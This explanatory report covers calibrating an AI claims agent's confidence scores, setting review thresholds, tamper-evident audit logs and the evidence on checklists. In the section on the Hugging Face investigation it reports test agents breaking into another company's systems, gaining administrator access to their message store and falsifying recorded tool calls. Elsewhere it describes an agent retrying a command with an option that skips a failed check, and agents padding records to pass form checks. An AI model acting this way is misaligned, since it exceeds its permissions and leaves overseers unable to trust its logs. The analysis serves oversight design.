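Coding agents gave better early warnings, with a midpoint AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested on a set of command-line tasks. The study suggests that early confidence is more closely tied to the result in these tasks because commands change files, which makes an approach harder to abandon. A claims agent is more like the research agents because it mostly reads until it pays. The insurer should test the score just before the payment, when the agent has read everything, and ignore the one it gave after the first page of the plumber's report.

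The end-of-task AUROC of 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the values near 0.55 for finished software repairs. The tasks and models differed, and the research agents rated their own work as they finished it, while a fresh agent rated the repairs. Either result could apply to insurance claims, so the insurer has to measure its own agent's AUROC.

Even a small change in when an agent gives its confidence score can affect the score. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked search agents for their confidence after the last search and again after the answer. The earlier score was better calibrated in all four versions of the model they tested. Altering the model's internal state at the earlier score shifted the later score much more than altering it at the answer did, so the agent seems largely to repeat its first estimate. Asking for the score after the agent has read the file but before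 it chooses might therefore give a better calibrated score.

#### Search results and error messages

The tools an agent uses can raise or lower its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools. They measured the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in every setting, so any rise was unjustified.

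| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, through a prompt | Tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ) | Web search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| General knowledge (HotpotQA) | Web search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code interpreter | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The likely reason is that a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. The claims agent has tools of both kinds. A program that calculates the settlement can report an error if a figure is missing. The file reader will return the first page of the plumber's report without any sign that the second page contradicts it. So the agent might be most overconfident about coverage, where it went wrong with the seeping joint. However, the model tested was very small, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds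 for models of the size an insurer would use.

### Can training fix the scores?

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities by rewarding it for them. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At each step the agent stated the probability that it would eventually complete the chore, and the basic reward was

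1 − (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the agent succeeded in the end and 0 if it failed. If the true probability of success is p, the average reward is highest at c = p, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

In the experiment, one version of the agent received a reward for completing chores and for stating its confidence in the required format, but none for accuracy. Its ECE was 0.42 before training and 0.43 after. In the four versions that also had a reward for accuracy, the ECE fell to between 0.05 and 0.12. A runtime rule that requires a confidence score is closer to the format reward, and on this evidence would not make the score more accurate.

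The improvement is less impressive than it appears. Average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, in a game where only 5.7% of steps belonged to a successful attempt. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. An agent that always stated a confidence of 0.057 would have an ECE of almost zero, but its scores would be useless for picking out failures.

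The ranking improved by less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. In the most confident tenth of early steps, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent got better at recognising chores it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. Similarly, an agent handling insurance claims might learn that disputed leaks are difficult without noticing that it had misread a particular report.

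Training can also improve an agent's calibration while making it less accurate. With one reward that Xuan and colleagues tested, the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B on a set of factual questions fell from 0.61 to 0.03, but its accuracy fell from 35% to 21%. The model had become very good at predicting its wrong answers, but it gave more of them. A reward that always ranked a right answer above a wrong one avoided this loss of accuracy, with an ECE of 0.19 and accuracy of 37%. An insurer buying an agent sold as calibrated should ask for its accuracy before and after the training.

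### Ten steps at 0.9

A threshold for single decisions says little about a long task. If the claims agent makes ten decisions, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Every record passes a threshold of 0.9, but about two claims in three contain an error. To get all ten decisions in a claim right 90% of the time, the agent would need a probability of about 0.99 of being right on each.

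Errors are rarely fully independent. If they cluster, as when one badly scanned report causes several mistakes in the same claim, more claims will be free of error, up to a limit of 90%. Some errors also don't matter, because the agent notices them later or they don't affect the payment. The 35% therefore illustrates a risk in the rule and shouldn't be read as a forecast for any particular agent.

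Matsnev tested the obvious remedy, multiplying the step scores together, and found that on the household tasks the product mostly reflected how many steps the agent took. The product predicted failure very well, with an AUROC of at least 0.90, but the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94 when Matsnev replaced the agent's scores with random numbers. Failed tasks took more steps, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product. A limit on the number of steps would have worked as well without any confidence scores.

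The insurer would do better to ask for one probability that the payment is correct, immediately before the agent makes it, and to compare that with the cost of a wrong payment.

### Setting a threshold from closed claims

The insurer doesn't have to trust the agent's scores in order to use them. It can run the agent on closed claims, group the results by score, and count how many in each group were right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 claims, of which the agent decides 800 correctly:

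| Stated confidence | Claims | Share right | Cost of acting | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 400 | 95% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.94 | 300 | 85% | $22,500 | $15,000 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 200 | 65% | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 35% | $32,500 | $5,000 |

The formula still requires a 90% chance of being right, but only the top group reaches it, so the agent should act alone only when its stated confidence is at least 0.95. This costs $40,000, with $10,000 from errors and $30,000 from reviews. Taking the scores at face value and setting the threshold at 0.90 would cost $47,500, only slightly less than the $50,000 for reviewing every claim. A threshold of 0.80 would cost $72,500, so the insurer would be better off reviewing every claim.

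The groups have to be large enough to show whether the true rate meets the required 90%. If 380 out of 400 decisions are right, the true rate is probably between 92% and 97%, which is above the requirement. If 38 out of 40 are right, the share is the same, but the true rate could be as low as 84%.

The insurer can also correct the scores, which is called recalibration. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and outcomes. The insurer then reads the corrected probability off the curve. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. With corrected probabilities, the insurer can apply the formula to claims of any value without building a new table for each value.

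Neither method adds information about which decisions are wrong. Platt scaling cut the ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex's repairs from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC before the correction was 0.58, and a correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't change it. The corrected scores would presumably lie close to the 35% success rate, so a threshold of 0.90 would send almost every repair to a human. Xu and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the average ECE of a search agent from 0.52 to 0.15, but the AUROC stayed near 0.54. Their training method gave a slightly worse ECE of 0.18 but raised the AUROC to 0.71, so it would be more useful to an insurer that wants to review only some of its claims.

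The closed claims also show where a confidence threshold is the wrong tool. Even in the top group, one decision in twenty is wrong. If an error costs L dollars, acting on a decision from this group without review costs 0.05 × L on average, which is less than a $50 review only if L is under $1,000. If the group is no more accurate on large claims than on small ones, the agent should never pay $4,200 without review, whatever its confidence score. A ceiling on payments would enforce this without using the score.

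### When the threshold stops being valid

A threshold set this way is valid only for one agent doing one kind of work. Replacing the model can invalidate it, as the opposite responses of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek to a higher threshold suggest. Adding a search tool, moving the confidence field or even improving the agent can also invalidate it. If the insurer trained its agent as Hathidara did and average confidence fell sharply, the old threshold might block nearly every claim.

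The claims can change while the agent stays the same. In the table, 380 of the 800 right decisions had a score of at least 0.95, or 47.5%, compared with 20 of the 200 wrong ones, or 10%. A score in the top group therefore multiplies the odds of being right by 4.75. Suppose a cold winter brings in many disputed leaks, and the agent's overall accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If the scores are otherwise as informative as before, the odds in the top group become

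(0.60 ÷ 0.40) × 4.75 ≈ 7.1

or a probability of about 88%. That is below the required 90%, so the agent should no longer act alone on any group, although its scores look the same as they did in the autumn. A change in costs has a similar effect. If a review became cheaper, at $20 instead of $50, the required probability would rise to 0.96 and the top group would fail for that reason.

The insurer needs new outcomes to notice any of this, and they become harder to get once the threshold is in use. Handlers see only the claims that the agent escalates, and a customer whom the agent wrongly pays has little reason to complain. So every month the insurer should have a handler decide a random sample of the passed claims again, without seeing the agent's answer or score.

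## What can an audit trail prove?

A handler who decides a passed claim again needs to know which documents the agent had, what it decided and what it then did. The audit trail should supply this, but how far the handler can rely on it depends on four separate properties:

- Completeness: every decision and action that matters has an entry.
- Integrity: nobody has changed or removed an entry since the software wrote it.
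- Truth: each entry was correct at the moment of writing.
- Attribution: the log links each action to a person who answers for it.

A log can have one of these properties without the others. If the claims agent records the cause of the seeping joint as "sudden escape of water", the entry will be false even if the insurer preserves it unaltered for ten years. Different components can help establish each property, but each component has gaps.

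| Property | What can vouch for it | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A component that every payment must pass through, or an outside record such as the bank statement | Actions that took another route |
| Integrity | Digests, if someone other than the log's owner keeps a copy | Changes made before that copy |
| Truth | The system in which the fact arose, such as the bank for the amount paid | Reasons and judgments, which no system observes directly |
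| Attribution | The login system and signed grants of authority | Someone using a shared or borrowed login |

### Which component writes the entry

Waxell's decision records contain only what the developer's program reports. A wrapper that intercepts tool calls records each call it receives, including the actual arguments, whether or not the agent or the program reports it. If the agent mistypes a $4,200 payment as $42,000, the wrapper records 42,000, even if the agent's own summary gives $4,200. The wrapper's record is therefore much better evidence of what the agent tried to do.

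*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for recording actions at this point. Software can both observe an action and write a protected record of it only while the agent is running. An inspector who reads the agent's code before release can't observe what the agent will do, and an auditor who studies the surviving records afterwards can't recover a field that nobody recorded.

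Interception doesn't guarantee a complete trail, though. If the developer's program also has the password to the payment system, it can pay a claim without going through the wrapper. An entry written before the tool runs proves only that the agent requested a payment. The insurer also needs the tool's reply, and ideally the bank statement, to show that the money left. The wrapper also can't verify the cause of the leak, because it has only the text the agent sent.

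### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain is a way of exposing later changes to a log. It uses a digest, which is a short value calculated from a longer piece of data. Each entry stores a digest of its own content combined with the digest before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the function that calculates the digest. Real logs often use SHA-256 for this, but a toy version is easier to follow. Add the claim number, the amount paid and seven times the previous digest, then keep the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 0.

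| Entry | Claim | Paid | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | $4,200 | 101 + 4,200 + 7 × 0 = 4,301 | 301 |
| 2 | 102 | $650 | 102 + 650 + 7 × 301 = 2,859 | 859 |
| 3 | 103 | $1,200 | 103 + 1,200 + 7 × 859 = 7,316 | 316 |

Suppose someone changes the payment on claim 101 to $3,500. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 601, but the stored digest is 301. If the editor replaces that digest with 601, the digest for claim 102 should be 959, but the log still has 859. Deleting claim 102 would also leave a mismatch, because claim 103 would then come directly after claim 101, whose digest is 301, and its own digest should be 410.

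The toy function has only 1,000 possible digests, so some changes don't alter the digest. For example, changing $4,200 to $3,200 still gives 301. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one.

Even with a perfect function, the chain doesn't show whether an entry is true. If the agent paid $4,200 and the program logged $2,400, the chain would protect the wrong figure. It also doesn't reveal decisions that were never logged. If the program fails to record claim 104, the three existing entries still verify. Deleting entries from the end also leaves a valid chain, because a log that stops at claim 102 ends in 859.

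The owner of the log can also rebuild it. An insurer that wanted to hide the size of the first payment could change it to $3,500 and recalculate the digests that follow, getting 601, 959 and 016. Every link would then be correct, so an auditor with only this version would find nothing wrong.

#### A copy that the owner can't change

Depositing the latest digest with an outsider at regular intervals, known as anchoring, exposes a rebuilt chain. If an external auditor received 316 as the third digest on Friday evening, a chain whose third digest is 016 can't be the one that existed then. The auditor's copy also exposes a log that someone has cut short. Until there is a dispute, the auditor needs only the digest, not access to the claims.

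Anchoring protects only entries recorded before a deposit. An insurer that deposits a digest every Friday could rewrite Thursday's claims on Friday morning, before the deposit. Hourly deposits would leave less time for such changes. Anchoring also does nothing about entries that were false when recorded or were never recorded.

A digital signature shows that whoever held a secret key approved the entry, so an agent or intruder without the key can't forge a signed entry. Nian and colleagues rank logs on a scale from 0 (no protection) through 1 (append-only) and 2 (hash-chained) to 3 (signed). But an insurer that holds the key can rebuild the chain and sign the new version, so if the insurer is under suspicion, a hash-chained log with an outside copy is stronger evidence than a signed log without one. Nian and colleagues also note that signing an old log can't show that it was unaltered before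 the signing.

### What an auditor has to be able to decide

*Auditable Agents* is mainly a position paper. Its main contribution is a list of five dimensions that a log must satisfy before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. These dimensions overlap with the four properties but group the requirements differently.

| Dimension | The auditor's question |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? |
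| Lifecycle coverage | In what context did it happen? |
| Policy checkability | Is there enough information to decide whether the agent followed the rules? |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? |
| Evidence integrity | Has anyone changed the record? |

Action recoverability has two measures, because a log entry can leave out details an auditor needs. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields recorded in those entries. If an auditor needs the tool, claim number, amount and result for each action, and the log lists every action but stores only the tool's name, coverage is 100% but fidelity is 25%.

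Lifecycle coverage concerns retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose a wrapper blocks the lapsed-policy denial because its explanation has only 38 characters, and the agent adds "Claim denied." and tries again. A log with only the final attempt would look as if the denial had passed on the first try. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure alone can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded, which is the central difficulty in proving that a log is complete.

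Policy checkability is the most useful idea of the five. Checking a rule against a log can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough to decide. If the insurer requires human approval for payments above $3,000 and its log has no field for approvals, nobody can check the rule from the log, however many entries it has. The insurer can find such gaps before an incident by writing down its rules and listing the log fields each one needs. This works for rules a program can evaluate, but Nian and colleagues leave open how to check rules that need interpretation, such as "don't disclose anything that could identify the customer".

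None of the five dimensions directly covers whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. Evidence integrity, as defined, concerns whether an entry was changed later. A log could therefore score well on all five and still contain a false account of the leak.

#### The experiments

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of results. For the first, they used a program to scan six well-known open-source agent projects for security faults. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. These are security findings, so they are only indirect evidence about logs. The count may also include false positives. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it automatically classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

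The evidence on delay is more directly useful. Aegis, a wrapper from the same research group, checks each tool call before allowing it, blocking it or holding it for a human. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the verdict in a signed hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, with 95% of calls under 14.7 and 99% under 23.1. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. For a claims agent that makes ten tool calls per claim, the added delay would be about a tenth of a second, which is too short to justify going without such a log.

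Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Its records identify the component that made each call, but not the whole chain of people and agents behind it.

The remaining experiment concerned text whose logs had disappeared. The method leaves a statistical mark in each agent's writing, which someone with the key can later use to identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in the main tests. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, the score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the competing methods scored below 5%, so the measure is probably stricter than a simple share of correct guesses. The insurer must also have installed the marking in advance, and the method doesn't recover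 the amount of a payment or whether anyone approved it.

All three experiments used the group's own tools, and none included a complete audit of a working system. They show that a good log can be kept with acceptable overhead, but not how often such a log lets an auditor reach the right verdict.

### What one commercial log contains

By default, Waxell's *Audit Policy* logs the inputs when a run starts and the output when it ends. It never blocks anything, and it still runs when another policy has blocked the agent, so the log includes the blocked attempt. This is sensible because an insurer will often want to know what its agent tried to do.

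Between the start and the end of a run, the policy logs only counts. For the seeping joint, the log might contain the claim, a count of six steps, a count of four tool calls and the output "paid $4,200". A reader couldn't tell from this whether any of the four calls opened the second page of the plumber's report. Waxell's package separately records individual tool calls with their results, so the insurer should keep those records for as long as it keeps the audit log.

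By default, the policy stores up to 500 entries per run. An administrator can change this limit or remove it by setting it to 0. The documentation doesn't specify which entries are lost when a run exceeds the limit. The default retention period is 90 days, but the policy only specifies this period, and the storage system has to enforce it. A customer who disputes a decision after four months could find that the log is gone, even where the law requires the insurer to keep it longer.

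Redaction, which hides sensitive values before they enter the log, can also remove evidence. Waxell hides any field whose name contains a listed word, regardless of case. Its documentation warns that adding "id" to the list also hides "client_id" and "request_id". It would also hide "amount_paid", because "paid" ends in "id". The built-in list, which an administrator can't switch off, includes "authorization", so Waxell would by default hide the name of the manager who approved a payment if it were stored in a field called "payment_authorization". The insurer can avoid this by renaming the field, but only if someone reads the log and notices the missing name before it is needed.

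The documentation doesn't mention a hash chain or signatures. Unless the storage system adds them, the log would be at level 0 on the scale in *Auditable Agents*.

### Recording who gave the authority

A log entry that reads "claims agent paid $4,200" names no one who can answer for the payment. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes an evidence record that includes the full chain of delegation. The record has six parts:

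- the chain of people and agents through which the authority passed;
- the control system's decision, such as to allow, change, pause or escalate the action;
- the clauses of the policy that led to this decision;
- confirmation from the network, identity, device and data controls that each carried it out;
- identifiers that connect the record to earlier and later steps;
- a cryptographic seal.

The record doesn't include the agent's explanation or confidence score. It shows why the control system allowed a payment, whereas Waxell's decision record contains the agent's reasons for choosing it.

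Each person or agent in the chain signs the grant of authority to the next, and nobody can pass on more than they hold. The authority left at the end is

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

where each K is the set of actions permitted at one step. Suppose a claims director may read files and pay up to $10,000, and lets the claims agent read files and pay up to $5,000. The agent then asks a helper to read the plumber's report and grants it reading only. The helper can't make payments, and an auditor can trace its authority back to the director. The signatures prove that the director granted the authority. They don't prove that the director knew about this claim.

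Such limits help when part of the log is missing. If the helper's records disappear, the auditor can't tell which files it read but can still conclude that it made no payment through the controlled system. That conclusion holds only if the helper had no other route to the payment tool. Tallam formally requires that what the auditor reconstructs from partial records include everything that really happened, and that it narrow as more records turn up.

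Under this design, nobody may edit a sealed record, so a correction is a new record that refers to the old one. Tallam argues that an auditor can run a recorded decision through the policy again and get the same result. But the decision also depends on what the agent did earlier in the session, which isn't one of the six parts, so the auditor would presumably have to rebuild that history from earlier records.

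Tallam tested the central decision-making software, and reconstruction worked in every trial. The design as a whole still needs a test with live agents.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR both published reports on the break-in on 26 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Together, the reports show what a large set of logs can establish about real agents.

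METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning trace. With these, the investigators could follow messages from writer to reader and put the main events in order.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated those times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. OpenAI's technical report, which draws on the company's own investigation, dates key events to the minute.

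Comparing records from two companies produced the most convincing link. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in on its systems. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had identified. These matches are stronger evidence than either company's log alone, because an error in one log would be unlikely to appear in the other.

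#### Were the records complete?

METR's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so METR could not tell from them how complete the evidence was. After METR raised this, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. Some of these were also in the first set.

To test the result, METR took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, so the copy of the messages was incomplete too. Many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not determine why.

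An insurer can use this test by picking 100 payments at random from its bank statement and looking for each one in the agent's log. If 3% of all payments are missing from the log, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to come from the bank statement because a sample of the log would never include a missing payment.

#### Were they true and unaltered?

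METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, that the command or output recorded for some tool calls differed from what had really happened. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests. It found no subtle ones but could not rule them out, because successful falsification might leave no evidence.

A hash chain would not have helped with these entries because they were already false when they entered the record. The finding also limits the case for interception, since a log of tool calls is strong evidence only if the agent can't interfere with the software that sits between the recorded command and its execution.

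OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its automated graders and monitors receive. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR studied, and neither report establishes whether they are.

The messages could also have been altered after they were written. METR thinks material changes were unlikely but could not rule them out, because agents had gained administrator access to the system holding the messages by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy them until 20 July. If OpenAI had stored a digest of the messages outside that system on, say, 13 July, the investigators could have checked the messages written by then against it.

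#### Who was responsible?

Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one login for the service that the agents used to exchange messages. An entry under that login could be traced to the research environment but not to an individual agent, so METR had to trace messages through the transcripts. It attributed about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, but said other models might have contributed a little. An insurer whose agents all pay claims through one login will have the same problem, which it can solve by giving each agent its own login.

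METR's remit largely excluded which people were responsible, the safeguards, and the causes of the behaviour in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover root causes as well, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's investigation involved six days at OpenAI.

#### Could anyone read them?

A complete log can still lead to a wrong account if nobody can check the summary. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had AI agents do much of the analysis, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without them,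 but it is less confident in its conclusions than it would be for a simpler incident.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to the same type of test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. More alerts followed on 5 and 19 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened between those dates. OpenAI therefore had relevant evidence two weeks before the break-in, and the failure at that point was in the response rather than the logging.

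OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of reasoning traces and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and METR's investigation did not assess it.

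## How do developers, agents and reviewers respond to the checks?

A check on a record's form gives developers and agents a reason to change the record, but not necessarily the decision. Waxell's error messages show the exact shortfall, such as "0/50 chars" for an empty explanation, so a developer can tell at once what to fix. The quickest fix is to lengthen the explanation, add another option or raise the confidence score, all of which can be done without rechecking what the record claims.

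A developer who sees that message in testing can prevent it from appearing again by adding a fixed sentence to the program. Another might copy the rules into the agent's prompt, instructing it to write at least 50 characters and report a confidence of at least 0.7. Both may simply be using the message to fix a program that keeps stopping, without intending to deceive anyone. If training rewarded an agent for records that pass the checks, it would reward acceptable text whether or not the agent's decisions improved.

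The agent can make the same repair if the program passes the error back to it. Waxell's sample code instead catches the error and returns a fallback response, which for the home insurer could mean referring the claim to a handler. This is safer because the agent gets no chance to pad the record, but it also sends the handler correct denials that failed only because the record was too short.

Retries weaken a check even when it starts out informative. Suppose 40% of the claims agent's wrong decisions fail the length check, but only 10% of its right ones do. If the agent is right on 80 claims in 100, passing at the first attempt raises the chance that a decision is right from 80% to 86%. Now let the agent rewrite a failed explanation twice, with the same chance of failing each time. The shares that eventually pass are

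wrong decisions: 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%
right decisions: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

and a pass raises the chance to only 81%. An agent that knows how many characters are missing would need fewer attempts. The insurer can preserve the original signal by storing the first version of each record and judging the decision by that.

A measure becomes less useful once people aim at it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. The insurer can look for signs of this in its own records. If many explanations have 50 to 55 characters and hardly any have 45 to 49, they are being written to just reach the minimum length. A cluster of confidence scores just above 0.7 would be a similar sign. The insurer can compare these records with those from before it turned on the rules to see whether the patterns are new.

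Agents sometimes try to get round checks on actions too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and its coding agent, Claude Code, tried again with an option that skips the check. Auto mode, which replaces human approval with an automated reviewer, blocks such attempts and tells the agent to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and hands over to a human. A limit on retries would also suit the claims agent, since a handler should probably look into why an agent needs four attempts to record a payment.

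### Surgical checklists

The evidence on required checks is better for hospitals than for software, because hospital researchers have counted deaths and complications as well as completed forms. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on a 19-item World Health Organization checklist studied at eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, whether antibiotics were given in the previous hour, and a count of sponges and needles.

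After this study, hospitals around the world adopted the list. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each adopted a checklist.

| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
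|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a very slight rise, so a modest benefit remains possible, but this range excludes the reduction of nearly half seen in the pilot.

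#### Why the results differ

One explanation is that Ontario's staff often didn't carry out the checks they reported. Reported compliance never fell below 98% after June 2010, but the hospitals supplied these figures themselves. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* summarises an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard, who thought the checklist probably failed because it was "not actually used". Leape cited British observations in which teams completed the checks before surgery in 55% of cases and the checks after it in 9%.

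Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, compared one institution's paperwork with what observers saw in its operating rooms. Documented compliance with the checklist was 100%, but observed compliance was 3.5%. These figures come from a single institution. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 13 studies of compliance and found that teams started the checklist in over 90% of cases, but completion varied widely. Teams performed the final part, before the patient leaves the room, least well.

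Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result. They describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients with a complete checklist and didn't fall among the rest. Completing the checklist may not have caused much of this difference, because staff are probably less likely to finish a form when a patient is in serious trouble. Urbach and colleagues think such selection accounts for much of the difference.

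Alternatively, the pilot may have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and people may work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, though the teams knew about the study either way. At the four hospitals in high-income countries, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% was not statistically significant.

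Selective publication could also have made checklists look better than they are. Of 101 Ontario hospitals that adopted the checklist, six then had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals. If only the six had published their results, every published result would have shown an improvement.

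Leape also argued that three months was too short to see an effect. Urbach and colleagues found similar results with longer and shorter intervals. Hospitals that adopted the list early did no better than those that waited, though early adoption is only a rough sign of enthusiasm. The Ontario patients also had less to gain on average, because about 61% of the procedures were day surgery, but deaths didn't fall significantly among inpatients or emergency cases either.

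Both explanations are probably partly right. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies. In one American study, hospital staff received training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% but deaths stayed at about 1%, so a checklist can evidently accompany a large improvement in one outcome without affecting another.

#### What the pilot hospitals changed

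Besides the form, each hospital in the pilot had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told the leaders where their hospital's care had fallen short, and the local teams trained staff with lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals had some educational programme or special measure, but the ministry didn't require formal team training.

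Even in the pilot, a count of completed steps could be a poor guide to results. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether each patient received six safety measures. At one of the poorer hospitals, no patient received all six before or after it adopted the checklist, so counting only complete sets would have shown no progress. Yet the share of patients with correctly timed antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. At a hospital in a richer country, 94% of patients received all six in both periods, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, chance or something the researchers didn't measure might explain that fall.

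The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. A hospital can overstate its own compliance, while a wrapper counts characters accurately. But the items on the surgical list refer to actions that protect patients, and 50 characters of explanation don't correspond to any step in handling a claim. The pilot therefore supports rules that name a step, such as opening every page of the plumber's report and entering the date of the loss, more than it supports a minimum length. The software can also check its own log to confirm that the agent opened the pages, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report, as Ontario relied on its hospitals' reports.

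### When does paperwork change the work?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audit requirements give organisations a reason to produce whatever is easy to audit. Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. Power warned that staff may then complete the forms and carry on as before, or shift their effort to what the auditors count.

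A fixed explanation in the claims program would be an example of detachment. In Matsnev's experiments, some agents completed fewer tasks when they also had to report separate uncertainty scores, which might be a small example of paperwork interfering with the work.

However, even a formal duty can change behaviour when someone reads the record and acts on it. The pilot hospitals received information about their own shortcomings, and some reorganised their care. The agency staff who had to analyse an unwanted forest-thinning plan found that the plan worked. At the insurer, a handler could read twenty decision records a week, compare them with the files and return the bad ones to the developer. If the developer used the same sentence for every claim, the handler would soon notice and tell them.

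Power's argument is therefore strongest against records that no one opens. If handlers read the explanations, a minimum length may be useful because it keeps them from wasting time on blank fields. The benefit depends on whether they can recognise a bad decision.

### Do explanations help reviewers?

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error or persuade the reviewer that there isn't one. Bansal, Wu and colleagues compared these effects in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

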